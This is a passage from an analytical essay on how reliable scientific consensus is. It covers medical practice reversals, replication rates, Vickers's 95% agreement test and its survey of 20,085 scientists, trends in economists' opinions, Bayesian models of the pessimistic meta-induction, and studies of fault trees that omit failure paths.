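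Trials that counted heart attacks found otherwise. In 1998 a trial of 2,763 women who already had heart disease found that hormones gave no protection. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a trial of 16,608 women, found 29% more coronary events among those who took oestrogen with progestin, a synthetic form of progesterone. Its investigators later concluded that hormones are unsuitable for preventing chronic disease. The evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence against a benefit, since a 2015 review found no effect on deaths from heart disease or from all causes.

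The nurses had chosen whether to take hormones, and those who did may have differed from the others in ways that affected their hearts. Suppose hormones do nothing, and an unmeasured trait divides women into a low-risk group, of whom 2% have a coronary event, and a high-risk group, of whom 6% do. If 80% of hormone users but only 30% of non-users are in the low-risk group, 2.8% of users and 4.8% of non-users will have an event, and hormones will appear to cut the risk by 42%. That is a big imbalance, and other differences between the studies probably contributed. For example, women in the 2002 trial were 63 on average when they joined, well past the age at which most women start hormones.

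### Why practices fail

The blood tests in the 1995 trial were a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for the result patients care about. Researchers use surrogates because heart attacks and deaths take years to accumulate, but a blood level changes in weeks. Nobody has refuted the 1995 measurements. The error was to assume that a treatment must reduce heart disease if it improves one step on the way to the disease. The same treatment can make another step worse.

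Doctors made similar inferences in many of the other reversed cases:

| Reason for believing in the practice | Practice | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate outcome: better blood oxygen in a series of 9 patients | Inhaled nitric oxide for acute respiratory distress | No clinical benefit in 5 trials with 535 patients |
| Small trial: deaths nearly halved among 200 patients | An antibody for severe bacterial infection | No reduction in deaths in a trial of 2,199 |
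| Plausible mechanism: more of the drug reaches the tumour | Chemotherapy straight into the liver's artery | Median survival of 14.7 months, against 14.8 with an ordinary drip |
| Observational data: better early recovery | Coronary bypass on a beating heart | More deaths within five years in one trial, no clear difference in another |
| Success in other patients | Two common antidepressants for people with Alzheimer's disease | Neither did better than a placebo |

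Before these reversals, no large trial had measured the result that mattered in the patients concerned. The reversals therefore fit the view that Stanford's new induction threatens explanations more than measured effects. They also show how easily experts can mistake an inferred effect for a measured one. The underlying science mostly survived. Oestrogen, for example, still changes blood cholesterol as the 1995 trial found. A high reversal rate for treatments is thus weak evidence that the biology behind them is false.

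### Comparison with social science

SCORE, the large replication programme in the social sciences, avoided some of the selection that affects the medical audits. Tyner and colleagues drew papers at random from 54 journals, so a claim did not need to look doubtful to enter the pool. Some selection came later, because research teams' interests, skills and resources affected which papers they retested. The teams started work on 198 of the 1,500 eligible papers and finished 164.

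SCORE's replications failed to reach significance in the original direction for 45% of claims, compared with reversal rates of 40%, 24% and 13% in the three audits of established practice. But SCORE tested single findings rather than practices already in use, and its failures include many effects that are probably real but smaller than originally reported. When van Aert and colleagues combined each original study with its replication, using several methods that correct for bias in the original, they could rule out a zero effect in 59.2% to 81.3% of pairs. Ioannidis would probably have classed many of the claims that failed to replicate as too strong rather than contradicted.

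*Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* argues that nobody can call the SCORE result low without first setting a target. This is fair for exploratory research, where a field whose results always replicated might be taking too few risks. The argument is weaker in medicine, because patients receive a treatment while it is still uncertain whether it works. The cancer practices that Haslam and colleagues counted had been used for a median of at least nine years before a trial reversed them, and one had been used for 50 years.

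## Whether strong agreement among scientists predicts that a claim will last

The medical audits don't record how many doctors believed in a practice before a trial reversed it. If most reversals happen to claims that many experts already doubted, a measure of agreement could tell us which claims are safe. Peter Vickers compiled the 2013 list of successful but false theories, but he also thinks that very strong agreement is a reliable sign that a claim will last. Vickers, in *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, summarises the test from his book *Identifying Future-Proof Science*:

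1. At least 95% of the relevant scientists would state the claim without caveats, and would call it an established scientific fact if asked.
2. The relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse in its perspectives.

Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, says that no claim meeting this test has ever been overturned, "despite enormous opportunity". He recommends judging claims by scientists' opinions because there is usually too much evidence for any one person to assess. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a claim that fails the test may still be true and last.

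Vickers's book lists 30 claims that he considers safe, such as that smoking causes cancer and that humans evolved from apes that lived several million years ago. In *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, he explains that such claims last because they are carefully worded. Biologists could revise everything they believe about how smoking causes cancer without giving up the claim that it does. He adds that even critics of realism such as Stanford and van Fraassen believe such established facts. The test of strong agreement therefore mostly picks out claims that the pessimistic meta-induction was never meant to challenge.

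Vickers's best evidence comes from cases where scientists agreed on something before they had instruments that could observe it. Satellites can now measure the movement of continents, and microscopes show the hexagonal ring of the benzene molecule and the double helix of DNA. Vickers says the consensus was right in every such case. These were real tests, because the instruments could have shown something else. But he chose the examples knowing how they had come out, and he names only a handful. Even if consensus were wrong a third of the time, it would still be right four times in a row about 20% of the time.

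### Continental drift and nineteenth-century physics

The most serious counterexample is the claim that continents do not move, which most geologists accepted until the 1960s. In North America, a 1926 symposium of petroleum geologists strengthened opposition to continental drift, according to *On the origin of continents* in Works in Progress. Vickers replies that the rejection of drift met neither of his conditions. From the 1930s to the 1950s, geologists in the United States, Britain and Australia tended to dismiss drift, while those in South Africa were more open to it.

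Nobody surveyed geologists in 1940, so any figure for their agreement is a reconstruction. Published statements may also exaggerate how much they agreed. The American geologist Arthur Mirsky recalled that he had sounded more hostile to continental drift than he was, because he enjoyed needling its supporters. An anonymous survey might have found considerable private doubt, which would support Vickers's argument. Or it might have found 97% agreement within the United States, in which case an American who consulted only American colleagues would have been badly misled.

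The philosopher David Harker, reviewing the book, imagined a slightly different history in which a diverse community of geologists still agreed that continents do not move. Vickers answers that this never happened. His reply would be more reassuring if we knew why some geologists dissented. If diverse communities nearly always include people who resist a false claim, the test is sound, but if the dissent was partly luck, scientists may all accept the next false claim.

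Physics before Einstein is a harder case. In 1903 the physicist Albert Michelson wrote that scientists had already discovered the most important laws of physics, and that new discoveries were very unlikely to replace them. Vickers excludes the physicists of that period because they were a small group of wealthy white people, at least 99% of them men, from a few Western countries. He says he can "raise the bar high" because he argues only that claims that meet his standard will last. He also suggests that a community with more women would have been more cautious, citing studies, including one of investors, that found men more prone to overconfidence.

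Mößner (2023), in *Science evaluation and future-proof science*, objects that Vickers never says in his book how much diversity is enough. She adds that a mix of genders and ethnic backgrounds makes a variety of perspectives more likely but does not guarantee it. Another reviewer, Inmaculada de Melo-Martín, suspected that the reasoning is circular, because we learn how much diversity is needed by looking at which claims lasted. Vickers replies that we can check some claims independently, as we have done for continental drift with satellites, and use those to set the standard. This would work in principle, but he has not used such cases to set a minimum level of diversity.

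Making the test stricter also shortens the record that supports it. If classical physics fails the test because nearly all physicists were men from a few countries, most other sciences must have failed for the same reason until well into the twentieth century. The "enormous opportunity" for a counterexample then covers only several decades.

We could still learn something from a record of that length. Suppose someone in 1970 had listed 30 independent claims that met the test, and all 30 were still accepted in 2020. If accepted claims had a half-life of 200 years, the chance of all 30 surviving would be only about half of 1%, so we could conclude that these claims were unusually durable. But if each claim had a 2% chance of being overturned within 50 years, the chance of all 30 surviving would be 55%. We could therefore conclude that such claims are rarely overturned, but not that they last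 forever. Nobody made such a list in 1970, and Vickers drew up his own from claims that scientists accept today, which leaves out any that have been overturned.

### Alexander's count of failed fields

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, tried to count failures of scientific consensus in Slate Star Codex's *How Common Are Science Failures?* to judge how likely it was that climate scientists were all wrong together for political or social reasons. He counted only failures since 1900 that involved a basic theory of a whole field and that everyone now agrees were wrong. Scientists also had to have stubbornly ignored a better view that was well known and had many supporters outside the field.

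He found three cases: Trofim Lysenko's theory of heredity in the Soviet Union, Freudian psychoanalysis, and behaviourism in psychology, at least in the strong form that denied that thoughts and emotions exist. He guessed that there had been about 50 important fields with room for about five major theories each, so three failures out of 250 gave a rate of 1.2%. He then added three failures that he suspected but did not name and three more that he might have missed, which raised the rate to 3.6%.

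Alexander guessed the figure of 250, and the three cases are the ones that came to mind. As a commenter pointed out, two of them come from a field he knew particularly well and the third is famous. If we count only psychiatry and psychology, his assumptions give two failures in ten chances, or 20%. Those fields may be worse than others, or he may have missed similar failures in fields he knew less about. His rules also exclude honest mistakes, so even an accurate count would be much lower than the reversal rate for major theories.

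Alexander later came to trust consensus more. By his own account, he had once been the kind of person who shares lists of ridiculed geniuses. When he checked the first ten names on one such list, only about three fitted the story, and most of the others had won acceptance within a few years. He had also thought he was defying the consensus on several subjects, including the unreliability of published research, but found that most scientists agreed with him or soon would. He admitted that his new view of consensus is hard to refute, because he could count any corrected error as a success for science. Still, his experience suggests that people often misjudge what scientists believe, so there is good reason to ask scientists directly.

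### Why agreement might track the truth

A good record would be more convincing if we knew what produced it. Vickers argues that science rewards critics, so if there were still room for doubt about a claim, more than 5% of scientists would say so. But he concedes that scientists may also join a majority because it is a majority, and he ultimately relies on the historical record. Alai, in *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science*, thinks the record is not enough, because if social pressure alone could produce 95% agreement, past successes would be poor evidence about the next case.

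Alai answers that risky predictions can persuade nearly everyone for good reasons. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune within about one degree of the position calculated from Newton's theory. A circle has 360 degrees, so a random guess had about a 1 in 180 chance of coming that close. Alai concludes that the assumptions needed for the prediction had a 179 in 180 chance of being true.

This last step leaves out how plausible the assumptions were beforehand, which also affects the result. If they had a 50% chance of being true, the prediction does raise their probability to 99.4%. If they were one of a thousand equally plausible sets, only one of which was true, it raises their probability to about 15%. Alai replies that scientists don't choose hypotheses at random. That is true, but the two sides disagree about how much better than random their choices are. Urbain Le Verrier, one of the astronomers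 who predicted Neptune, later used the same approach to predict a planet inside Mercury's orbit, but no such planet exists.

Alai draws a weaker conclusion than Vickers does. Alai thinks that 95% agreement shows that a claim is at least partly true, but not which part is true, so the problem of hindsight remains. For example, someone who has only seen European swans may believe that all swans are white. The belief is false, because some Australian swans are black, but it works well in Europe because part of it is true.

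### Asking 20,085 scientists

Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024) tested a way to measure agreement among scientists in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*. Their June 2023 survey went to 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries. In nearly every case, an academic at the scientist's own institution sent a short email with a link to one statement, that science has shown "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. They received 6,807 replies, a response rate of 33.9%, which is high for this kind of survey.

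Overall, 93.2% agreed or strongly agreed. This is less than the 95% that Vickers requires, for a claim about as secure as any in recent medicine. Lack of expertise does not explain the shortfall, since physicists agreed at a rate of 93.5%. (When Vickers put the same statement to a conference audience of philosophers of science, more than 95% agreed.)

Wording mattered much more. At Argentina's national research council, only 78% agreed with the original statement, which used the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt". The organisers suspected that the phrase had sounded awkward in Spanish, or that an email from a philosopher had made people think about the nature of certainty. Six months later they asked scientists there whether scientific evidence shows that a virus causes COVID-19, and 142 of the 143 who replied agreed. The new wording seems to have raised agreement by about 21 percentage points,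 so a threshold of 95% means little unless everyone uses the same question.

People who replied late were also less likely to agree. Agreement was 95.2% among the first 4,505 replies, which implies about 89% among the remaining 2,302. If the scientists who never replied resembled the late repliers, agreement among everyone invited would be about 91%.

Vickers and colleagues suggest treating 93% as a baseline, so that another claim also counts as having a solid consensus if a future survey with similar wording gets about the same result for it. This is sensible, though it replaces the book's fixed threshold with a comparison.

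The organisers have since recruited 80 institutions with about 50,000 scientists, and hope to survey them repeatedly. Such surveys could reveal regional splits like the one over continental drift, or show that scientists privately doubt something they think their colleagues believe. If the organisers asked now about many claims with 60% to 99% agreement, and asked again in 2050, they could also calculate how often each level of agreement had collapsed, which people arguing from history have to guess. The surveys would still measure opinion, so a false claim that everyone went on believing would count as a success.

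### Economists' opinions since the 1970s

Economists have already run surveys like this on a smaller scale. *Consensus among economists 2020* (Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez, 2021) compares four surveys of American Economic Association members. The table shows the percentage who agreed with a proposition, including those who agreed "with proviso".

| Proposition | 1990 | 2000 | 2011 | 2020–21 |
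|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floating exchange rates are an effective arrangement | 95 | 95 | 97 | 98 |
| Tariffs and import quotas usually reduce general welfare | 95 | 94 | 95 | 95 |
| A large federal budget deficit harms the economy | 86 | 80 | 75 | 61 |
| A minimum wage raises unemployment among young and unskilled workers | 82 | 73 | 74 | 65 |
| Antitrust laws should be enforced vigorously | 70 | 73 | 87 | 93 |
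| A large trade deficit harms the economy | 67 | 51 | 63 | 35 |

A survey in the 1970s found 90% agreement that minimum wages reduce employment among low-wage workers, according to a Bloomberg article quoted by FEE, a free-market advocacy group. Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez leave that survey out of their comparison because it chose its sample differently, but their figures still show a large decline, with unqualified agreement falling from 63% in 1990 to 30% in 2020–21. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, traces the first serious weakening of the consensus to research that David Card and Alan Krueger published in the 1990s. They compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage, with others across the border in Pennsylvania, and found no loss of jobs.

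Most of those surveyed still accept the proposition in some form, so this is not a reversal, but a claim that nine in ten economists once accepted is now openly disputed. As with COVID-19, the wording affects the result. In 2015, only 26% of a panel of leading economists agreed that a $15 minimum wage would "substantially" lower employment. In a later poll, 45% agreed that it would lower employment for low-wage workers in many states.

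The four surveys share 22 propositions, which allows a rough test of whether strong agreement lasts. Seven of the propositions had at least 80% agreement in 1990, and a majority still agreed with each of the seven in 2020–21, though agreement had fallen sharply on those about budget deficits and the minimum wage. Opinion on the other 15 was more divided in 1990. By 2020–21, the majority had switched sides on four of these, and respondents were evenly split on a fifth.

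That would be expected if stronger agreement lasts longer, but with so few propositions the difference could be chance, and a large majority must lose more support before it becomes a minority. The people who replied also changed. Only about 22% of those invited answered the latest survey, which was online, while the earlier ones went out by post. Some propositions are about what governments should do, so opinions on them can change with people's values as well as the evidence.

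None of these propositions would meet Vickers's test, because he does not allow caveats. Only 69% of economists agreed about tariffs without a proviso in 2020–21. The surveys therefore can't show how long agreement that meets his test lasts, but they suggest that 80% or 90% agreement with provisos can erode within a generation.

Agreement has lasted best on fairly modest claims that scientists have checked by direct observation, such as that continents move. It seems more fragile when experts have mainly inferred an effect from theory. Many economists expected a minimum wage to reduce employment because a higher price normally reduces demand, much as doctors expected hormones to protect the heart because they improved cholesterol. But the case against tariffs also relies heavily on theory, and economists' agreement about it has barely changed in thirty years.

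## From a reversal rate to confidence in a claim

Estimating the chance that a claim is right from its field's reversal rate requires more information, starting with how common true claims were before anyone tested them. If scientists in some field overturn a tenth of their accepted claims within a generation, that alone does not justify giving every claim in the field a 90% chance of being right.

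### When true theories are rare

Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, argues that Laudan could be right about the historical record even if success is a good test of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a case in which one theory in 50 is true, every true theory succeeds, and 5% of false theories succeed as well. Write T for "the theory is true", S for "the theory is successful", and P(T|S) for the probability of T given S. Bayes' theorem then gives:

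P(T|S) = P(S|T)P(T) / [P(S|T)P(T) + P(S|not-T)P(not-T)] = (1 × 0.02) / (1 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.29

Out of 1,000 theories, 20 are true and all 20 succeed, but 49 of the 980 false ones also succeed. Success is strong evidence because it raises the probability that a theory is true from 2% to 29%. Still, 71% of successful theories are false because so few theories were true to begin with. Even Laudan's ratio of six successful false theories to each successful true one is compatible with only 5% of false theories succeeding, if scientists proposed 120 false theories for every true one. If half of today's theories are true, the same success rates imply that about 95% of the successful ones are true.

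Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, replies that nobody can say which unsuccessful false theories belong in the count. It might include only the proposals of eminent scientists, or everything in the journals. Adding more failed ideas to the total lowers the error rate without changing the theories that scientists accept. This is a serious problem for measuring the rate, but a long list of failures still doesn't show that success is an unreliable sign of truth.

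Realists can make the same mistake. Colin Howson pointed out that the no-miracles argument also ignores how rare true theories might be. Sprenger (2015), in *The probabilistic no miracles argument*, works out what the argument requires. He replaces truth with the weaker property of empirical adequacy, which a theory has if it fits all the data that anyone could ever collect. Let h be the probability that a theory is empirically adequate before we learn of its success, and s the probability that an inadequate theory succeeds. If adequate theories always succeed, success makes adequacy more likely than not only when s is less than h/(1 − h). So if a quarter of inadequate theories succeed, h must already be above 20%. (Sprenger prints a third, but his inequality gives a fifth.)

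Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann suggest estimating the base rate of true theories in a field from how often its theories succeed when tested. Nyström (2025) sets out their argument in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*. If at most a share k of false theories succeed, then the share of all theories that are true is at least the share that succeed minus k. In a field where half of the tested theories succeed and k is 5%, at least 45% must be true. Florian Boge asks why the success of older theories should be evidence about a new one. He says that even if some weather forecasters in ancient Greece did fairly well, we needn't expect the same of a forecaster we know nothing about. Nyström answers that without special information about a new theory, we should treat it as a random draw from its field, and that a critic who thinks it differs should say how.

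That seems right as statistics, but the result depends on k, and Laudan meant his list to show that k is large. Boge gives another argument that k can be large. Suppose a field's theories fall into five equally large groups that contradict one another. Then at most 20% of the theories can be true, so if half succeed, at least 37.5% of the false ones must succeed. Nyström accepts this and concludes that realists would have to give up their assumption that k is low in such a field.

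### When a few fields produce most of the failures

Marc Lange identified a different fallacy in 2002. Saatsi explains it with a company whose ten-member board has had 240 changes of membership in ten years. All the changes could have involved one seat while the other nine members stayed, so a member can't infer from the turnover alone that most of the board will be gone within a year.

A single field that changes its theories often can account for most discarded theories. Imagine 20 fields that each accept one theory at a time. Nineteen have never changed theirs, and the other has discarded 60 and now holds its sixty-first. Scientists have then discarded 60 of the 80 theories they accepted, or 75%, although at any moment no more than one of the 20 accepted theories was due to be replaced. Lange concludes that the pessimist needs a stronger premise, that at most times in the past, most of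 the theories then accepted were false.

Saatsi replies that this doesn't weaken Laudan's attack on the link between success and truth. A successful false theory counts against that link whether it came from a fast-changing field or a slow one. If success is the only evidence for a theory, he thinks, the theories in the nineteen quiet fields are no better supported than the discarded ones. This defends Laudan's argument against Lange, but it doesn't help forecast reversals. The best data for forecasting come from tracking everything a field accepted on one date, as Neuman's team did with heart guidelines, because then a fast-changing topic can't contribute more failures than it had claims at the start.

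### What long stability adds

The long survival of theories in the nineteen quiet fields may also be evidence for them. In a 2019 book, Sprenger and Hartmann developed an idea of Fahrbach's into a model in which long survival supports a theory. If many good rivals existed, scientists would probably have found one by now, so a long period without one suggests that few exist.

In their model H means that the theory is empirically adequate, S that it is successful, and Aⱼ that it has exactly j rivals, including any that nobody has thought of. A rival must meet the field's theoretical requirements and fit the present data, but predict something different in future. The model makes four assumptions:

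1. p(Aⱼ) = p(A₀) × (1 − p(A₀))ʲ, where p(A₀) is the probability that there are no rivals. However many rivals we know to exist, the chance that there is another stays the same.
2. p(H|Aⱼ) = 1/(j + 1). The theory is as likely to be adequate as each of its rivals.
3. p(S|H) = 1, so an adequate theory always succeeds. The chance that an inadequate one succeeds, p(S|not-H), is left open.
4. The chance that a successful theory with j rivals stays stable for some decades is wⱼ = e^(−½(j/α)²), where e is about 2.718. The number α measures how conservative the field is. With ten rivals, stability has a 4% chance if α is 4 and a 97% chance if α is 40.

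The probability of H given both success and stability is then

Σ p(Aⱼ) wⱼ × 1/(j + 1), divided by Σ p(Aⱼ) wⱼ × [1/(j + 1) + p(S|not-H) × j/(j + 1)],

where Σ means adding up the terms for j = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

Suppose a fairly sceptical person sets p(A₀) at 0.05, which means expecting 19 rivals on average, and thinks that 30% of inadequate theories succeed. The probability that the theory is adequate starts at 0.16 and rises to 0.38 if the theory succeeds. If the theory also stays stable, the probability rises to 0.73 in a field where α is 4, but only to 0.42 in a conservative field where α is 40.

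Nyström (2025), in *Theoretical Stability and Scientific Realism*, objects that Sprenger and Hartmann give no way to tell which kind of field we are in. He first repairs the argument for the realist. If scientists in a field used to replace their theories regularly, they were evidently able and willing to find rivals. A long stable period after such a history is surprising, and realism could explain it. How long earlier theories lasted also gives a better time window than the 30 to 50 years Sprenger and Hartmann suggest. If those theories typically lasted a century, 50 years without a replacement is not surprising.

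He then argues the other side. Current theories are so exceptionally successful that looking for replacements is a poor use of money and careers. We should therefore expect stability whether or not rivals exist. For example, the successes of Newtonian mechanics convinced physicists that they could solve new problems within it, so they put little effort into a different theory of gravity even when Mercury's orbit did not fit.

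To model this, Nyström replaces the fourth assumption with wⱼ = 1/(j + 2) + 0.5, which keeps the chance of stability above one half however many rivals there are. For the same sceptic, the table compares this version with the others, including the simpler one in Sprenger's original paper. The middle column gives the chance of stability, averaged over the sceptic's initial expectations about rivals.

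| Chance of stability with j rivals | Average chance of stability | Probability of adequacy after success and stability |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(j + 1), Sprenger's first version | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| α = 4 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| 1/(j + 2) + 0.5, Nyström's version | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| α = 40 | 0.85 | 0.42 |

The more we expected stability anyway, the less we learn from it. Nyström also considers a stronger sceptic, who sets p(A₀) at 0.01. With α at 4, success and stability together persuade this person that the theory is probably adequate as long as fewer than 72% of inadequate theories succeed. In Nyström's version the limit falls to 7%, hardly better than the 5% that applies without any evidence of stability. (He prints 75%, 13% and 8%, but his equations give these slightly lower figures.)

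Nobody has measured α for any field, so the model can't settle whether current theories are safe. Under the model, the relevant evidence is how much effort scientists have put into finding alternatives. Stanford's evidence on cautious funding suggests a high α, though it is indirect. Nyström adds that realists should want more exploratory research even if they expect it to fail, because a theory that survives a serious search for rivals has better support than one that nobody challenged.

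### Turning a half-life into an annual risk

We can convert a reversal rate from one period to another. If claims have a half-life of L years and the risk of being overturned is the same every year, the share not yet overturned after t years is 2^(−t/L). Poynard's team reported a half-life of 45 years for liver research, which implies an annual risk of 1 − 2^(−1/45), or about 1.5%, and a ten-year survival rate of 86%. If a share f of claims were overturned within t years, the annual risk is 1 − (1 − f)^(1/t).

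Little may follow from the prediction that a claim will eventually fail. *Small-r realism* (Norton, 2026) gives the example of a 20-year-old who can expect, on average, to live another 20,319 days. Someone who lives that long and concludes every morning that today is not their last will be right 20,318 times and wrong once.

However, the assumption of a constant risk is usually wrong. An accepted claim's risk of being overturned probably falls with age, if only because weak claims tend to be overturned first. Suppose half of a field's claims are fragile, with a 5% annual risk, and half are solid, with a 0.1% annual risk. The average risk is 2.6% in the first year. After 30 years, only about a fifth of the fragile claims remain, and the average risk among the surviving claims has fallen to 1.0%, although no individual claim has become safer. An old claim therefore deserves more confidence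 than a new one from the same field, provided people have been testing it.

For claims that are still standing, Ruhmkorff, in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, recommends survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The simplest version divides the number of reversals by the total number of years the claims stood. Suppose scientists have reversed 10 of 100 claims, after eight years on average, and the other 90 have stood for an average of 20 years so far. That is 10 reversals in 1,880 claim-years, or about 0.5% a year. This method avoids treating the 90 surviving claims as either permanently safe or missing data.

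### Claims that could outlive their framework

Often the thing at risk is a general theory or set of methods, and what we care about is a particular claim that experts have reached by using it. The two need not fall together, since Fresnel's formulas for reflected light are still correct although the ether is gone. If r is the probability that the framework fails, then

P(claim) = (1 − r) × P(claim if the framework holds) + r × P(claim if it fails).

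Suppose r is 0.15, roughly the ten-year risk of reversal for a half-life of 45 years. If the claim has a probability of 0.8 when the framework holds and 0.3 when it fails, its overall probability is 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.725. The possibility of a reversal lowers the probability by 7.5 percentage points, which is r multiplied by the gap between 0.8 and 0.3. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.85 would give 0.68, which wrongly assumes the claim is certainly false if the framework fails. If the claim is equally probable either way, as with a directly measured effect, r makes no difference.

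The formula has a larger effect on claims that the experts reject. If a claim has a probability of 0.05 within the framework and 0.4 outside it, the same r of 0.15 doubles its probability to about 0.10. A geologist in 1940 might have reasoned this way about continental drift, and would have had a reason to keep investigating the idea but little reason to believe it.

The probability of the claim if the framework fails is the hardest number to set, because we would need to know something about what would replace the framework. The value of r is also uncertain, since a historical rate misses false frameworks that nobody tested and includes any true ones that experts wrongly abandoned. If the experts already allowed for the chance that their framework is mistaken when they chose 0.8, the formula counts that doubt twice.

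### Choosing the reference class

All these calculations need a reversal rate, but any claim belongs to many reference classes with different rates. For example, a new finding about a heart drug is a scientific claim, a medical claim, and perhaps a claim from a small non-randomised study.

Ruhmkorff distinguishes global inductions, which project the failures of past science onto all of current science, from local ones about a single field or method. He thinks the global version fails for two reasons. It undermines itself, because it uses inductive reasoning to conclude that the results of inductive reasoning in science can't be trusted. It also ignores what he calls attrition, in which ruling out false theories can make the remaining ones more likely. When Hercule Poirot finds that his first five suspects have alibis, he becomes more suspicious of those who are left, rather than inferring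 that nobody committed the murder.

Attrition helps only if the true theory is among the candidates. Ruhmkorff models this with an urn that held 99 white balls for false theories and one red ball for the true one, with a 10% chance that the red ball leaked out before the first draw. After 50 white balls have been drawn, the chance that the red ball is gone is 18%. After 99, it is 92%. The chance that the next ball is red also rises, from 0.9% at the start to about 8% for the last ball. So a long run of failures can make the current theory more likely to be true than its predecessors were and still leave it probably false. Ruhmkorff objects that scientists never have a full list of candidates at the outset, and that the result depends on the initial guess about the leak. Both objections are fair, but they weaken the case for confident optimism as much as the case for pessimism.

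He is more hopeful about local inductions and builds one from Ioannidis's study of highly cited medical papers. Of the 34 claims that other researchers had properly retested, 14 (41%) turned out to be wrong or much too strong. The unit being counted is clear, the studies come from a short period and used similar methods, and the likely causes of error, such as small samples, are known. The conclusion applies only to early findings on a question.

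Narrower classes contain fewer cases, so their rates are less certain. Five of Ioannidis's six non-randomised studies failed, a rate of 83%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. A common compromise is to pull the narrow rate towards the wider one. Counting the 31% rate for all 45 of his claims as ten extra cases gives an estimate of (5 + 3.1)/(6 + 10), or 51%. The choice of ten is a judgement about how similar the two groups are, and someone who thinks non-randomised studies are very different should use a smaller number.

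### Evidence for the claim itself

Norton thinks the pessimistic meta-induction has a worse fault than a badly chosen class. People who use it discount the evidence for present theories without examining it, an objection he credits to Psillos. Ptolemy's mistake in putting the earth at the centre, for example, is not a good reason to doubt that the planets orbit the sun. Norton also holds that an induction is legitimate only if facts about its subject support it. Facts about chemical elements, for instance, let us infer an element's melting point from one sample. The philosopher Elay Shech looked for facts that would connect past failures with present theories across all of science, such as a shared method or style of explanation, and found nothing uniform enough. Norton accepts past failures only as a secondary reason for caution.

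This is persuasive against the global argument but less so against a local rate, where shared methods can provide the kind of supporting fact that Norton asks for. Many people also cannot assess the evidence for a claim themselves, so a track record may be the best information they have.

Anyone who can assess the evidence should combine it with the track record. If experts later rejected 20% of comparable past claims, a new one starts with odds of 4 to 1 in its favour. Further evidence that is ten times as likely to turn up when the claim is true as when it is false raises the odds to 40 to 1, a probability of about 98%. But that evidence has to be better than what supported the past claims, because the 20% already reflects how often evidence of that quality misled people. Astronomers, for example, can point to spacecraft that reach other planets by relying on a sun-centred solar system,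 a kind of test that Ptolemy's theory never passed.

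## Failure paths left out of risk models

To estimate a system's chance of failure, engineers list the ways it could fail, give each a probability and combine the probabilities. Any failure path missing from the list counts as impossible. Stanford argued that scientists regularly overlook serious rival theories, and people who list failure paths may be just as prone to leave some out. The usual safeguard is a catch-all entry for unlisted paths, but somebody still has to decide what probability to give it.

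### Why a car will not start

A fault tree is a diagram that begins with a failure and branches into its possible causes. For *Fault trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed college students a tree of reasons why a car might not start. One group saw six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two more groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they could see. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average answers:

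| Branch | Full tree | First pruned tree | Second pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| Consistent figure for "all other" | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

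The last row adds the removed branches' share to the original 7.8%. In the first pruned tree, the missing branches had accounted for 39 percentage points, and people moved only about 6 of those points (16%) to "all other". In the second, they moved 28%. Most of the rest went to the branches still shown. In a follow-up study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower overall chance that the car would fail to start.

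The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Mechanics who saw the first pruned tree assigned 21.5% to "all other", while the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree implied it should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing probability to "all other" and the students moved only 16%, but the sample included just 29 mechanics.

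The experiment compares one group's judgments with another's, not with repair records, so it shows that people are inconsistent but not which tree gives the better estimate. The pruning also removed something as obvious as the ignition system. A real analyst is more likely to forget something obscure, so the catch-all estimate may be less wrong in practice.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the shortfall. People may find it hard to think of causes the tree omits, be unsure which branch an unlisted cause belongs to, or trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. These explanations suggest, in turn, asking people to write down causes before they estimate, defining the branches more sharply, and warning people that the tree is incomplete. Writing down causes can't help with a cause that nobody can think of.

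Splitting the catch-all branch into parts, such as "other electrical faults" and "other mechanical faults", would probably raise the total weight people give it. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that people gave a branch more weight when they saw it as two branches. But splitting has this effect on any branch, whether or not it deserves more weight, so an analyst who splits the catch-all may give it too much.

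### How many hazards a review finds

In a hazard review, a team lists what could go wrong at each step of a design or procedure. Researchers can check such a list against recorded incidents. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a data bank. They judged that four common review methods would have identified 55% of the factors that contributed to these incidents. The figure was 66% for physical factors, 49% for human factors, and 33% for factors in management and information. These are estimates of what a review would have found, and a real team might have done better or worse.

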